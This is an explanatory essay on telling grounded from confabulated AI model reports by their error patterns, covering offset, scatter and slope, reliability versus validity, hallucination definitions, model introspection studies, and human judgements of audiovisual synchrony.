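# Stable bias and erratic error as signs of grounded or fabricated model reports

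## The question and the terms it needs

AI models describe many things that their users cannot easily check, such as when a sound occurs in a video, which protein a drug acts on, or how the model arrived at its answer. Some of these reports depend on the thing they describe, while others are plausible text with no such connection, and readers usually cannot tell which is which. One possible way to tell is to compare many reports with the truth and look at the pattern of errors.

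Suppose an experimenter delays the sound in each of five videos by a known amount, then has three systems process all five. Each system reports how late the sound is, in seconds.

| True delay | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.0 |

System A's answer is 0.2 seconds too high on every video. Like a bathroom scale that wasn't zeroed, it has a constant error, and subtracting 0.2 would correct every answer. It is hard to see how a system could do this without picking up the delay from the video. System B's errors range from 0.3 seconds too low to 0.5 seconds too high, and its answers do not rise with the delay. It seems to be guessing, though five answers are too few to rule out that it measures the delay with a lot of noise.

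System C shows why steady error doesn't always mean real measurement. It answers "in sync" for every video, and would do so however many times each was repeated, yet it may not use the sound. "In sync" is its *default answer*, the answer a model gives whatever the truth is. The table reveals this only because the true delay varies, which makes C's error grow from zero to 0.6 seconds. If the experimenter had delayed every video by 0.3 seconds, C would have been 0.3 seconds too low each time, and its errors would have been as constant as A's.

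The *offset* is the average signed error, or how far the reports fall above or below the true value on average. The *scatter* is the spread of the errors around that average. System A has an offset of 0.2 seconds and no scatter. System B's offset is only 0.08 seconds because its errors nearly cancel, so a small offset doesn't show that a system is measuring anything. An experimenter can measure scatter over repeats of one question or over different true values, so any mention of scatter needs to specify which. System C has no scatter over repeats but a lot over different delays.

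### Why one question gets several answers

An experimenter learns something from repeating a question to a language model only because the model often gives more than one answer. A language model is a program trained on a large body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Given the text so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities, and the software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, a step called *sampling*. The software adds that token to the text, and the process repeats until the answer is complete. Because each new token affects the scores that follow, a different draw early on can change the rest of the answer.

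*Temperature* is a setting that controls how uneven the token probabilities are. The software divides every score by the temperature T before converting the scores to probabilities, so a token with score z gets a probability proportional to e^(z/T). *GenAI and GraphRAG*, an online course from the database company Neo4j, gives an example with three candidate words, whose order stays the same at every temperature. At temperature 1, their probabilities are 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%. At 0.5, the most likely word rises to 86.7% and the least likely falls to 1.6%. At 2, those two probabilities are 50.6% and 18.6%. NYU's *Effect of Temperature* uses the unfinished sentence "The sun is shining and the sky is". At 0.1, a model will probably complete it with "blue" every time. At 2.0, the completions may include "listening to old radio static".

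A model often gives different answers to the same question even at temperature 0, where the software always takes the most probable token and the answers ought to be identical. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in 2025, Horace He sent an open-weight Qwen model the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses matched for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as Queens, New York, and eight gave it as New York City.

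The cause is that servers process requests from many users in batches. The size of the batch affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and rounding makes a sum depend on that order. When two tokens have nearly equal scores, a tiny difference decides which one is chosen. With routines that keep the order fixed, all 1,000 texts came out identical. Some scatter over repeats can therefore reflect how busy a server was. Some scatter is only in wording, as with Queens and New York City, which are both correct.

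Experimenters cannot always choose the temperature either. Real Python, a programming tutorial site, notes that Anthropic's interface rejects any value except 1.0 for models released after Claude Opus 4.6. Researchers can still ask such a model the same question many times, but they cannot use temperature to control how much the answers vary.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) includes a small test that shows what repeating a question can reveal. The researchers asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to respond only if it knew. Three attempts produced 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. His birthday is in autumn. They argue that birthdays follow no pattern, so a model has nothing to generalise from when a date appears once or not at all in its training data. If a fifth of the birthdays in the data appear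 exactly once, their theory predicts that a model will get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong after its first stage of training. In their view, later training does not fix this, because most tests of models give a point for a lucky guess and nothing for "I don't know".

Kalai and colleagues also asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK. The correct answer is 1, but in ten trials DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3. These errors are always too high and never large, rather like those of a counter with an offset. But ten repeats of one word cannot show whether the model counted anything. Testing that would require changing the word and checking whether the answer changes accordingly.

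### Accuracy is not grounding

Such errors are usually called *hallucinations*, but people use the term loosely. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) quotes Merriam-Webster's definition, which covers any plausible but false or misleading response from an AI algorithm. Kalai and colleagues also use the word for plausible falsehoods, but they note that it is commonly defined instead as output that is not grounded in the training data or the prompt. Here a hallucination is a plausible false statement that a model presents as true. Calling a statement a hallucination in this sense is a judgment about its content and leaves open where that content came from.

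The content of a *grounded report* depends causally on the thing it describes, even if the report is inaccurate. A *confabulated report* lacks that dependence but reads as if it had it. System A's reports are grounded, though all of them are wrong. System C's report on the first video, where the delay was zero, was correct, but it was a confabulation if System C did not use the sound.

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, makes the same distinction for models' reports about themselves, treating accuracy and grounding as separate requirements. A model may correctly describe itself as "a transformer-based language model" because it learned that phrase in training, without examining its own architecture. The description is grounded only if it would have been different had the internal state been different. Lindsey tests this by planting a known concept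 in the model's internal activations and checking whether the report changes.

In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) similarly require that a causal process link the internal state to the report. They give one example that fails this condition and one that meets it. In the first, they asked Google's Gemini Pro 1.5 for a short poem about elephants and an account of its creative process. The model reported having "read the poem aloud several times", which it had no means of doing. They argue that it most plausibly imitated the way people describe their own writing.

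The example that meets the condition is a model estimating its own temperature. When asked outright, the older Gemini Pro 1.0 mostly denied having one. Comșa and Shanahan then told it to write a sentence about elephants and judge from that sentence whether the setting was high or low. At 0.5 it produced a plain statement about the largest land animals and the verdict "LOW". At 1.5 it produced "Relentless hordes stampeded across flood plains for love hidden in quivering scents" and the verdict "HIGH". The temperature affected the sentence, which in turn affected the verdict. Comșa and Shanahan offer these as illustrations. They say the verdicts are not always right, but they did not measure how often they are.

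Lindsey would not count the temperature verdict as introspection, because Lindsey requires the information to travel by an internal route, and here it travels through text the model has already written. Whether or not the verdict is called introspection, it is grounded as long as a different setting would have led to a different verdict.

Reports about the world need slightly different treatment from self-reports. If a model states someone's birthday without having the date in its prompt or being able to look it up, its answer can depend on the date only through training texts that record it. An answer that depends on the date in this way counts as grounded. A self-report that only repeats a sentence learned in training does not count as grounded, even if it is true, because the model's current state is available to consult.

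A single response can contain both grounded and fabricated claims. In one of Lindsey's trials, the model Claude Opus 4.1 correctly identified a planted concept and added that it felt "overly intense". The identification passed the test for grounding. The remark about intensity may be embellishment, but the experiment could not test this.

### Two opposite meanings of "confabulation"

The word *confabulation* comes from clinical work on memory, where it refers to patients filling gaps with false accounts without intending to deceive. Language model researchers have applied it to nearly opposite patterns of error.

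Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, use "confabulation" for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. An answer is arbitrary if it changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed, the number that starts off the random draws. For example, when asked for the target of the cancer drug Sotorasib, a model given identical instructions sometimes correctly names the mutant protein KRAS G12C and sometimes names a different mutant, G12D. They exclude answers that are consistently wrong because the training data contained a misconception. Semantic entropy measures how widely repeated answers differ in meaning.

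In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (October 2026), Kim, Gal and colleagues proposed defining confabulation by whether an error persists. They put each question to a model in 30 paraphrases, with several instructions and five sampling settings. If the model is never right under any of these conditions and never expresses uncertainty, the error is a confabulation. If it is right even once, they call the error a *semantic illusion*. The name comes from a well-known trick question. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, people answer "two", although they know that it was Noah.

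| Answers over repeats and rewordings | Farquhar and colleagues | Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Sometimes right, sometimes wrong | Confabulation | Semantic illusion |
| Never right, and wrong in different ways | Confabulation | Confabulation |
| The same wrong answer every time | Not confabulation | Confabulation |

Under the newer definition, the Sotorasib answers are not confabulation, although Farquhar and colleagues chose them to explain the term. The definitions do agree on the middle row. Kalai's three birthdays would belong in that row if no rewording of the question ever produced the right date or an admission of ignorance.

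Kim and colleagues have some evidence that persistent errors come from missing knowledge. By their definition, 36% of the wrong answers from two fairly small open models were confabulations. When they added an instruction inviting the model to say "I don't know", that share fell to 4%, and the share of expressed uncertainty rose from 2% to 32%. This fits the idea that a model fills gaps because it wasn't offered an alternative. But the size of the drop is partly due to the scoring rule, under which a question no longer counts as a confabulation if the model admits uncertainty in any one condition.

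Neither usage has become standard. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, from April 2026, still links confabulation to inconsistency across repeated answers. *ReFACT* (2025), a collection of test items on scientific errors, uses the word in a third sense, for fluent and plausible text that contains subtle factual mistakes, whether or not the answer changes when repeated.

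Defining confabulation by error pattern gives a label that can be computed from a model's answers, but the definition can't be used to test whether error patterns reveal invention, because it assumes that they do. Here, *confabulated* means only that a report does not causally depend on the thing it describes. A confabulated report may be stable or erratic, and it may be right by luck. Farquhar and colleagues detect variation in meaning when one question is repeated, and Kim and colleagues isolate error that persists after rewording. How well either one tracks confabulation has to be tested empirically.

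The evidence on this question comes from measurement theory, from experiments in which people and models judge whether sounds and sights coincide, and from asking models the same factual questions many times. Other researchers compare models' accounts of themselves with records of what the models did, or intervene directly on the models' internal activations.

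## What measurement-error theory says

Engineers, chemists and psychologists have to check whether an instrument responds to the quantity they want to measure. They often describe the instrument's errors with a simple equation that applies equally well to a language model reporting a number.

Let T be the true value (not temperature, as before) and R the report. Then

R = a + bT + e

The *slope*, b, is how much the report changes when the true value rises by one unit. A slope of 1 means the report changes by the same amount as the true value, and a slope of 0 means it does not change with the true value. The constant a shifts every report by the same amount, and e is random error that averages zero. JCGM, the international committee that maintains the standard vocabulary of measurement, calls the slope *sensitivity* and defines it as the change in an instrument's reading divided by the change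 in the quantity measured. Chemists can get it from a calibration curve, which plots readings against known values, according to the entry *sensitivity of a measuring system* in the dictionary of terms from IUPAC, the international chemistry union.

Subtracting T from both sides gives the error:

R − T = a + (b − 1)T + e

The offset is the average of this error, which is a + (b − 1) times the average true value. If the slope b is 1, the offset is a. Otherwise, it also depends on which true values the experimenter chose.

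The scatter comes from the variance of the same expression. Adding a constant does not change a variance, so a drops out. Multiplying T by (b − 1) multiplies its variance by (b − 1)². If e is independent of T, the two remaining variances add:

Var(R − T) = (b − 1)²Var(T) + Var(e)

Errors can vary across different true values because the reports are noisy or because they fail to track the truth, in which case the error changes whenever the truth does. When an experimenter repeats one question, the true value T stays the same, so Var(T) is zero and only noise makes the errors vary. Repetition therefore gives no information about the slope of reports on true values.

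### Three reporters

Suppose the true values are 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, which could be sound delays in tenths of a second. Three reporters give the following answers. The scatter is the standard deviation of the errors.

| | Reporter A | Reporter B | Reporter C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth is 2 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| Truth is 4 | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| Truth is 6 | 9 | 6 | 6 |
| Truth is 8 | 11 | 6 | 5 |
| Truth is 10 | 13 | 6 | 13 |
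| Offset | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Scatter over true values | 0 | 2.83 | 2.68 |
| Slope | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Mean squared error | 9 | 8 | 7.2 |

The true values are 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10. Reporter A always adds 3 to the true value. Reporter B always reports 6, so its errors are 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4, which average zero. The variance of the true values is 8 and B's slope is 0, so the formula gives an error variance of (0 − 1)² × 8 = 8, or a standard deviation of 2.83, all of it because B's reports don't change with the true value.

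Reporter C's errors are 3, −3, 0, −3 and 3, which also average zero. The true values and C's reports both average 6. Multiplying each true value's distance from 6 by the matching report's distance from 6, and adding the products, gives 4 + 10 + 0 − 2 + 28 = 40. The slope is this sum divided by the sum of the true values' squared distances, which is also 40. The slope is therefore 1, so the scatter in C's errors is all noise.

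B and C have almost the same offset and scatter, so only the slope separates them. But five reports are too few to be confident about C's slope. Its standard error is about 0.55, which puts the estimate less than two standard errors above zero, so a guesser could do as well by luck. With four reports at each true value and the same noise, the standard error would be about 0.27, and luck would be an unlikely explanation.

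*Mean squared error*, a common overall score for accuracy, is the squared offset plus the variance of the errors, which gives 9 + 0 for A, 0 + 8 for B and 0 + 7.2 for C. A has the worst score, although it is the only one of the three whose reports would be perfect after subtracting a constant. Averaging can improve C's reports if the noise changes from one repeat to the next. Neither subtraction nor averaging helps with B, because its answers contain no information about the truth.

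A slope below 1 can make reports more accurate. Multiplying the distance between each of C's reports and the average of 6 by 0.53 lowers the slope to 0.53, but it also lowers the mean squared error from 7.2 to 3.8. The noisier the reports, the further they should move towards the average. A system with no information about individual cases does best by answering 6 every time, as B does. Training that penalises squared error therefore pushes a system towards a default answer if it cannot detect the thing in question, and towards a slope between 0 and 1 if it detects it poorly.

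### What happens when the truth never changes

As with Systems A and C earlier, if the true value never changes, no number of trials can distinguish a reporter that tracks it from one that gives a default answer. If the true value is always 3, for example, Reporters A and B both give 6 every time.

Without noise, the equation for a constant error of 3 at a true value of 3 is a + (b − 1) × 3 = 3, which has two unknowns and therefore more than one solution. It holds for A (a = 3, b = 1), for B (a = 6, b = 0), and for a reporter whose answers change half as much as the truth does (a = 4.5, b = 0.5). Testing at a second true value would distinguish the three. If the truth were 5, A would report 8, B would still report 6, and the third reporter would report 7.

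A default answer can also look like skill when the true value happens to match it. If the truth had been 6 throughout, B would have been right every time. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027) describes a real case from an experiment by Strachan and colleagues on theory of mind, the ability to work out what others know and believe. LLaMA2-70B did poorly on most of the tests but beat both humans and GPT-4 on a difficult one about social blunders. It was rigidly biased towards treating characters as ignorant, and it failed to adjust when the researchers added scenarios implying that a character did know.

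Whether B's errors count as bias or variance depends on the calculation. If we calculate them separately for each question, B has a bias of 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 and no variance over repeats, so its mean squared error of 8 is entirely bias. If we calculate them across all five true values, B's average error is zero and the same 8 is entirely variance. Anyone reading measurements of bias and variance in language models needs to know which calculation produced them.

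### Trueness and precision

ISO's *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results* (2023), an international standard for testing laboratories, describes these two kinds of error in terms of trueness and precision. *Trueness* is how close the average of many results is to the true value, and its usual measure is bias, the difference between the two. *Precision* is how closely independent results agree with one another, and its usual measure is the standard deviation. *Accuracy* covers both. ISO notes that precision "does not relate to the true value", so a laboratory can calculate it without knowing that value.

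ISO distinguishes two extreme conditions for measuring precision. Under *repeatability* conditions, one operator tests identical items with the same method and equipment, in one place and within a short time. Under *reproducibility* conditions, different laboratories use the same method with their own operators and equipment. For a language model, the nearest equivalent to repeatability is sending the same prompt several times with the same settings. A test closer to reproducibility would change the prompt's wording, the server or the model version.

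A model can do well on the narrow test and badly on the broad one. Lin reports that GPT models seemed to have human-like preferences in moral dilemmas, but many of those preferences reversed when Oh and Demberg changed the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". Lowering the temperature can also make a model's reports more repeatable without giving it any better access to what it describes.

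Both of ISO's conditions require identical test items, so the true value doesn't vary. A laboratory could measure repeatability and reproducibility perfectly and still have no estimate of the slope. Reporter B would pass both tests, since it reports 6 in every laboratory.

Assessing trueness requires a reference value, and a good one isn't always available. Where there is no established, certified or consensus value, ISO allows the average of a specified population of measurements to be used instead. This hides any offset that all the measurements share. If five models each report a delay 0.2 seconds too long and their average is used as the reference value, every model will appear to have no offset.

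### Fixed and proportional bias

ISO also warns that bias can differ from one level of the measured quantity to another. *Linear regression analysis for comparing two measurers or methods of measurement* (2010), a paper for pharmacologists and physiologists, distinguishes *fixed bias*, where one method reads higher or lower than the other across the whole range, from *proportional bias*, where the two methods diverge progressively. In the equation, a slope of 1 with a nonzero intercept *a* indicates purely fixed bias, and any other slope indicates proportional bias.

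A kitchen scale that reads 5% too heavy is off by 5 grams at 100 grams and by 50 grams at a kilogram. The error isn't constant, but the readings still clearly depend on the weight, and anyone who knows the percentage can correct them. A reading can therefore be grounded without a constant offset, as long as it rises with the weight.

Ordinary least squares, the usual method for estimating the slope, assumes that the experimenter has fixed the true values, as when someone delays a soundtrack by a known amount. If the "true" values are themselves noisy measurements, the estimated slope comes out too low. In the example above, the true values have a variance of 8. Adding independent measurement error with a variance of 2 would reduce Reporter A's estimated slope from 1 to about 8/(8 + 2) = 0.8, although A tracks the truth perfectly.

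The 2010 paper recommends ordinary least products regression, also known as geometric mean regression, for comparing two methods that both have errors. This makes sense when both methods work, but the regression can't show whether one of them works, so it is unsuitable for detecting fabrication. The size of its slope is the standard deviation of the reports divided by that of the reference values, so a guesser whose guesses are as spread out as the reference values gets a slope of 1 or −1.

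JCGM also notes that sensitivity may depend on the value of the quantity measured, so a single slope may not describe an instrument across its whole range. The measurement vocabulary published by India's National Physical Laboratory defines a *dead band* as the widest interval over which the quantity can change without a detectable change in the reading. Suppose a model answers "in sync" for every delay up to 0.3 seconds and tracks longer delays well. An experimenter who tried only delays in that range would find a slope of zero and wrongly conclude that the model was using a default answer everywhere. Ruling out a dead band requires testing true values that are far enough apart.

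### Why reliability is not validity

Psychologists call a measure *reliable* if it gives consistent scores and *valid* if the scores reflect what they are supposed to reflect. The two are related, because noise hides real relationships. Split the report into a part S that would recur on a second attempt and random noise e. Reliability is then the share of the variance that recurs, Var(S)/Var(R). The noise is unrelated to the truth, so only S contributes to the correlation between R and T:

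corr(R, T) = corr(S, T) × √reliability

A correlation cannot exceed 1, so the observed correlation cannot exceed the square root of the reliability. In Lin's example, a personality test with a reliability of 0.40 can correlate at most 0.63 with a perfectly measured criterion. If Reporter C's errors are random and independent from one report to the next, its reliability is 8/15.2, or 0.53, and its correlation with the truth is 0.73, which equals the ceiling because the truth is the only stable component of C's reports.

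This argument gives an upper bound but no lower bound. Suppose Reporter D gives the length of each clip in minutes when asked for the delay. The clips with delays of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 last 8, 2, 6, 10 and 4 minutes, and D gives those same answers every time it is asked. Its reliability is therefore 1, but its slope and its correlation with the delay are both 0.

D's answers vary from clip to clip, which makes it harder to catch than a reporter with one default answer. Lin compares giving a language model a personality test to putting a clinical thermometer in boiling water. The thermometer stays at its maximum reading, which reveals little about the water's temperature. Consistent test scores may likewise come from the test's limits rather than any property of the model. Lin also notes that a bias absorbed from training data shifts scores in a consistent direction, so a test–retest check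 won't find it.

In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) argued that every test combines a trait with a method, and that people's scores vary systematically because of both. The variation due to the method is called *method variance*. For example, a person who tends to agree with any statement will get a stable score on a questionnaire, but some of that stability comes from the habit of agreeing.

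Campbell and Fiske define reliability as agreement between two attempts to measure the same trait by methods as similar as possible, and validity as agreement between two attempts to measure it by methods as different as possible. One of their examples is a 1934 study that measured schoolchildren's courtesy, honesty, poise and "school drive" with both peer ratings and a word-association test.

The children's ratings had reliabilities of .74 to .89. But when Campbell and Fiske compared the two methods' scores for the same trait, the correlations were only .10 to .16, while ratings of different traits by the same method correlated between .63 and .78. A child with high ratings for courtesy usually had high ratings for school drive, which suggests that the raters were mostly reporting a general impression.

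Some of the disagreement between methods must be due to noise, since the word-association test had reliabilities of only .28 to .42. When two measures are noisy, their correlation can be no higher than the square root of the product of their reliabilities, which is .48 to .57 for these four traits. The observed correlations are so far below this limit that noise cannot explain all of the disagreement.

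Physical apparatus can produce the same effect. Campbell and Fiske cite measurements of hunger and thirst in rats made with an activity wheel. The two drives correlated .87, about as strongly as each measure correlated with itself on a retest. When the experimenter measured hunger with both the wheel and an obstruction box, the two hunger measures correlated only .48.

Language models also show method variance. Lin cites work by Sühr and colleagues in which models agreed with both "I am an extrovert" and "I am an introvert". A researcher who used only the first statement could repeat it many times and find what looked like a stable trait. Including the opposite statement reveals the tendency to agree. Campbell and Fiske's more general remedy is to measure several traits by several methods, because a high correlation between traits measured by the same method could reflect either related traits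 or the shared method.

### Splitting the variance by source

Whether a report is reliable also depends on what the experimenter varied. *Generalizability theory* is a set of statistical methods for dividing the variance in scores among its sources. Brennan (1992) explains it in *An NCME Instructional Module on Generalizability Theory* with an invented test of writing ability, in which each person answers several essay prompts and several raters mark each essay. The analysis estimates how much scores vary because of differences between people, prompts and raters, and because of interactions among them. For instance, one person may write better on one prompt and another person on a different one.

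| Source of variance | One prompt, one rater | Average over three prompts and two raters |
|---|---|---|
| Person | .25 | .25 |
| Prompt | .06 | .02 |
| Rater | .02 | .01 |
| Person × prompt | .15 | .05 |
| Person × rater | .04 | .02 |
| Prompt × rater | .00 | .00 |
| Everything else | .12 | .02 |

Averaging over three prompts divides the prompt variance by three, and averaging over two raters divides the rater variance by two. Variance from a source that involves both prompts and raters is divided by six. The variance between people stays the same, because those differences are what the investigator wants to measure.

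If the aim is to rank people, a prompt that is equally hard for everyone doesn't affect the result. Only the sources that affect people differently count as error, and they add up to .09, so the reliability-like coefficient is .25/(.25 + .09), or .74. If the actual level of each score matters, the shared effects of prompts and raters also count, which raises the error to .12 and lowers the coefficient to .68. For the same reason, an offset common to all reports leaves their ranking intact but makes each of them wrong.

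Brennan then supposes that another investigator intends to use the same three prompts every time. The person-by-prompt variance of .05 no longer counts as error, because it will recur on each occasion. The coefficient rises to .30/(.30 + .04), or .88. The essays and marks are the same, but this investigator can't draw conclusions about results with different prompts.

Experiments on language models can have the same structure, with videos or factual questions in place of people, wordings in place of essay prompts, and repeated samples in place of raters. Sending one wording a thousand times is like keeping the essay prompts fixed, so the answers look more dependable than they would be under new wordings. Kim and colleagues' test is broader because it uses 30 paraphrases of each question.

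Even a perfect coefficient does not show that reports are grounded. In generalizability theory, a person's *universe score* is their average score over all the prompts and raters the investigator would accept. It need not be the true value of anything. If Reporter D gave the clip's length under every wording and in every sample, all the variance in its reports would count as universe-score variance, and its coefficient would be 1.

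### When a slope comes from a shortcut

Reporter D had a slope of zero only because the lengths of those clips were unrelated to the delays. Suppose another set has delays of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, and each clip's length in minutes is the same number as its delay. D still reports the length, so every report is now correct, with no offset, no scatter and a slope of 1. D matches A on scatter and slope and has a smaller offset and mean squared error, although only A uses the actual delay.

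Clip length is a *shortcut* here, a cue that usually varies with the thing reported. If Z is the cue, D's reports follow R = a + cZ + e. When the true value rises by one unit, the report changes by c times the typical change in the cue. The estimated slope will therefore be positive whenever c is positive and the cue tends to rise with the true value, even if the true value has no effect on the report. Lin's example is Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to involuntary changes in its handler's posture.

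To rule out a shortcut, an experimenter has to break the link between the cue and the truth. One way is to change the delay but not the clip's length, which will change A's answers but not D's. Another is to change the length but not the delay, which should affect only D's answers. The equivalent for Clever Hans is to use a handler who doesn't know the answer, so that the handler's posture can't give it away.

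Chemists run into the same issue when a sample contains several substances. In the measurement vocabulary, *selectivity* means that the values an instrument gives for one quantity are independent of the other quantities present. JCGM's *selectivity of a measuring system* gives, as one example, a procedure that measures creatininium in blood plasma without any influence from glucose, urate, ketone or protein. An instrument can be sensitive without being selective. The horse's answers rose with the right answer, but only because the handler's posture changed with it.

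If an experimenter assigns delays to clips at random, no cue already in the clips can systematically correlate with the delay. This is true even of cues nobody has thought of, though in a small set of clips some may still correlate with it by chance. But adding the delay can create a new cue. Delaying a soundtrack may leave a silence at the start of the clip, and a model could measure that silence without comparing sound and picture. Its reports would depend on the delay, but they would fail on any clip without the silence.

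The case for intervention also follows from a causal theory of validity, which Lin takes from Borsboom and colleagues. A measure is valid only if the attribute exists in the system and changes in that attribute cause changes in the score. The second condition is close to the definition of a grounded report. The first matters most when models describe themselves. A model may consistently endorse "I worry about the future", but no pattern in its answers shows that the worry exists.

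### How much evidence a stable error provides

The value of a stable error as evidence depends on how often each kind of reporter produces one. Bayes' rule makes this exact. In terms of odds, which are the probability that a report is grounded divided by the probability that it is not,

odds after seeing the pattern = odds before × P(pattern | grounded) / P(pattern | fabricated)

The last fraction is the *likelihood ratio*. If it is 1, the pattern is no evidence either way, however striking it looks. The percentages below are invented for illustration, on the assumption that half of all reporters are grounded.

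| Pattern observed | Grounded reporters showing it | Fabricating reporters showing it | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the reporter is grounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same error on every repeat of one question | 60% | 50% | 1.2 | 55% |
| Same nonzero error at several different true values | 40% | 10% | 4 | 80% |
| The same, after breaking the link with shortcuts | 40% | 1% | 40 | 98% |

The evidence in the first row is weak because any reporter with a default answer will produce a stable error. If default answers were more common, and 80% of fabricating reporters showed a stable error, the likelihood ratio would fall to 0.75. A stable error would then be evidence against grounding and would lower the chance of grounding from 50% to 43%.

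The test in the second row rules out reporters that always give the same default answer, since the error of a fixed answer changes with the truth. The 10% of fabricating reporters that still pass mostly use shortcuts, and the test in the third row removes most of those. The tests also exclude some grounded reporters because they have proportional bias or too much noise. Passing is still stronger evidence of grounding, because the share of fabricating reporters that pass falls much further than the share of grounded ones.

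The final chances also depend on the starting odds. If only one reporter in ten were grounded, the three chances would be about 12%, 31% and 82%. The same calculation works for erratic error. In the first row, 40% of grounded reporters and 50% of fabricating ones do not repeat their error exactly. Seeing the error vary over repeats would therefore lower the chance that a reporter is grounded only from 50% to 44%.

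Researchers have to get real percentages from reporters whose grounding they can establish in some other way. People judging whether a sound and a flash happen at the same time are a good example, because they are clearly using their eyes and ears, but their judgements often have a constant offset.

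## Human judgements of whether sight and sound coincide

Astronomers came across constant timing errors long before psychologists studied them. In the late eighteenth century, an observer timed a star by watching it cross a wire in the telescope while listening to a ticking clock. Mollon and Perkins (1996), in *Errors of judgement at Greenwich in 1796*, describe how Nevil Maskelyne, the Astronomer Royal, dismissed his assistant David Kinnebrook because their timings differed by 800 milliseconds (ms). Yarrow, Jahn and colleagues (2011), in *Shifts of criteria or neural timing*, add that the dismissal may have had more to do with Kinnebrook's recent refusal of a marriage that Maskelyne had suggested.

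The astronomer Friedrich Bessel later investigated such differences. Astronomers could correct for them by adjusting each observer's timings by a fixed number, the *personal equation*. The correction works only if the observer's error stays the same from star to star. Each star crosses the wire at a different moment, so an assistant who invented the times could not have stayed 800 ms away from Maskelyne. A steady gap is therefore good evidence that both men were timing the stars, though it doesn't show which of them was right.

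### From single answers to a curve

Modern experimenters set the true lag themselves. On each trial they show a flash or a speaking face and play a sound slightly before or after it. They then ask the participant either whether sight and sound happened at the same time (a *simultaneity judgement*) or which came first (a *temporal-order judgement*). Lags here are positive when the sound comes after the sight.

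Experimenters repeat each lag many times and plot the share of each answer against the lag, which gives a *psychometric curve*. For order judgements, the share of "light first" answers rises from near zero when the sound comes well before the light to near 100% when it comes well after. For simultaneity judgements, the share of "same time" answers rises to a peak and then falls.

The *point of subjective simultaneity* is the lag at that peak, or the lag at which order answers split evenly. To a person whose point is 50 ms, a sound that is 50 ms late seems on time. If asked to state lags in milliseconds, that person would presumably give answers 50 ms too low, so the point measures the person's offset. The *temporal binding window* is the range of lags that a person usually accepts as simultaneous, and it measures tolerance. Researchers place its edges at different heights on the curve, such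 as 50% or 75% "same time" answers, so widths from different papers are not directly comparable.

The table shows an invented person whose point is 50 ms, next to someone who ignores the sound and always gives the same answer.

| Lag (ms) | "Same time" answers, person who perceives the lag | "Same time" answers, person who ignores the sound |
|---|---|---|
| −500 | 0% | 100% |
| −200 | 11% | 100% |
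| −100 | 50% | 100% |
| 0 | 89% | 100% |
| 50 | 94% | 100% |
| 200 | 50% | 100% |
| 300 | 11% | 100% |
| 500 | 0% | 100% |

A person who perceives the lag between sight and sound makes many errors when it is small and none when it is half a second, while a person who does not perceive it is wrong as often at half a second as at a twentieth of a second.

Cecere, Gross and Thut (2016), in *Behavioural evidence for separate mechanisms of audiovisual temporal binding*, measured such curves with a white ring and a tone, each lasting 10 ms. They used 13 lags from −500 to 500 ms and presented each one 20 times per block. "Synchronous" answers became less common as the lag grew in either direction, and dropped faster when the sound came first. They give 100 to 150 ms as the typical tolerance for early sounds and 200 to 250 ms for late ones. One suggested reason is that light travels faster than sound,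 so people have more experience of late sounds.

Cecere and colleagues also calculated d′ ("d-prime"), a measure of how well a person tells two situations apart. It is calculated by converting the shares of "synchronous" answers at zero lag and at some other lag to numbers of standard deviations on the normal curve, then subtracting the second number from the first. Someone who says "synchronous" equally often at both lags scores zero, whether they say it rarely or often. For two-way answers, d′ therefore measures roughly what the slope measures for numerical reports. Before training, participants averaged 1.58 when the sound came first and 0.98 when the flash came first.

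### How stable are tolerance and offset?

In *Synchrony perception of audiovisual speech is a reliable, yet individual construct*, Gijbels, Lalonde and colleagues (2025) asked 18 adults to judge whether the sound and picture coincided in videos of people talking. The adults did this twice within a month, and the analysis included 17 of them. Each session had 480 trials, with words, nonsense words and reversed speech against a background of other voices. The sound lagged the picture by one of eight intervals from 0 to 500 ms. The width of a person's window was the lag at which half of their answers were "same time".

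Widths in the two sessions correlated at 0.71, and the intraclass correlation, which measures how closely the two sets of values agree, was 0.82. The mean change in width was 4 ms, and about two thirds of the changes fell between −41 and 33 ms. The variance between people was about five times the variance between one person's two sessions. For ordinary words, individual widths ranged from 125 to 378 ms.

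These people's answers depended on the lag, so they were not just repeating a default answer. At most lags, a participant answered "same time" either nearly always or hardly ever, and the share of "same time" answers at each lag correlated 0.91 between sessions.

Some of the stability may have come from the equipment, because participants used their own computers at home. A laptop that plays sound 40 ms late would make its owner's window look about 40 ms narrower in both sessions. Gijbels and colleagues acknowledge that hardware differences could have inflated the differences between people. They note that their software's timing varies by less than 9 ms from trial to trial, but a computer's constant delay would not show up in that variation.

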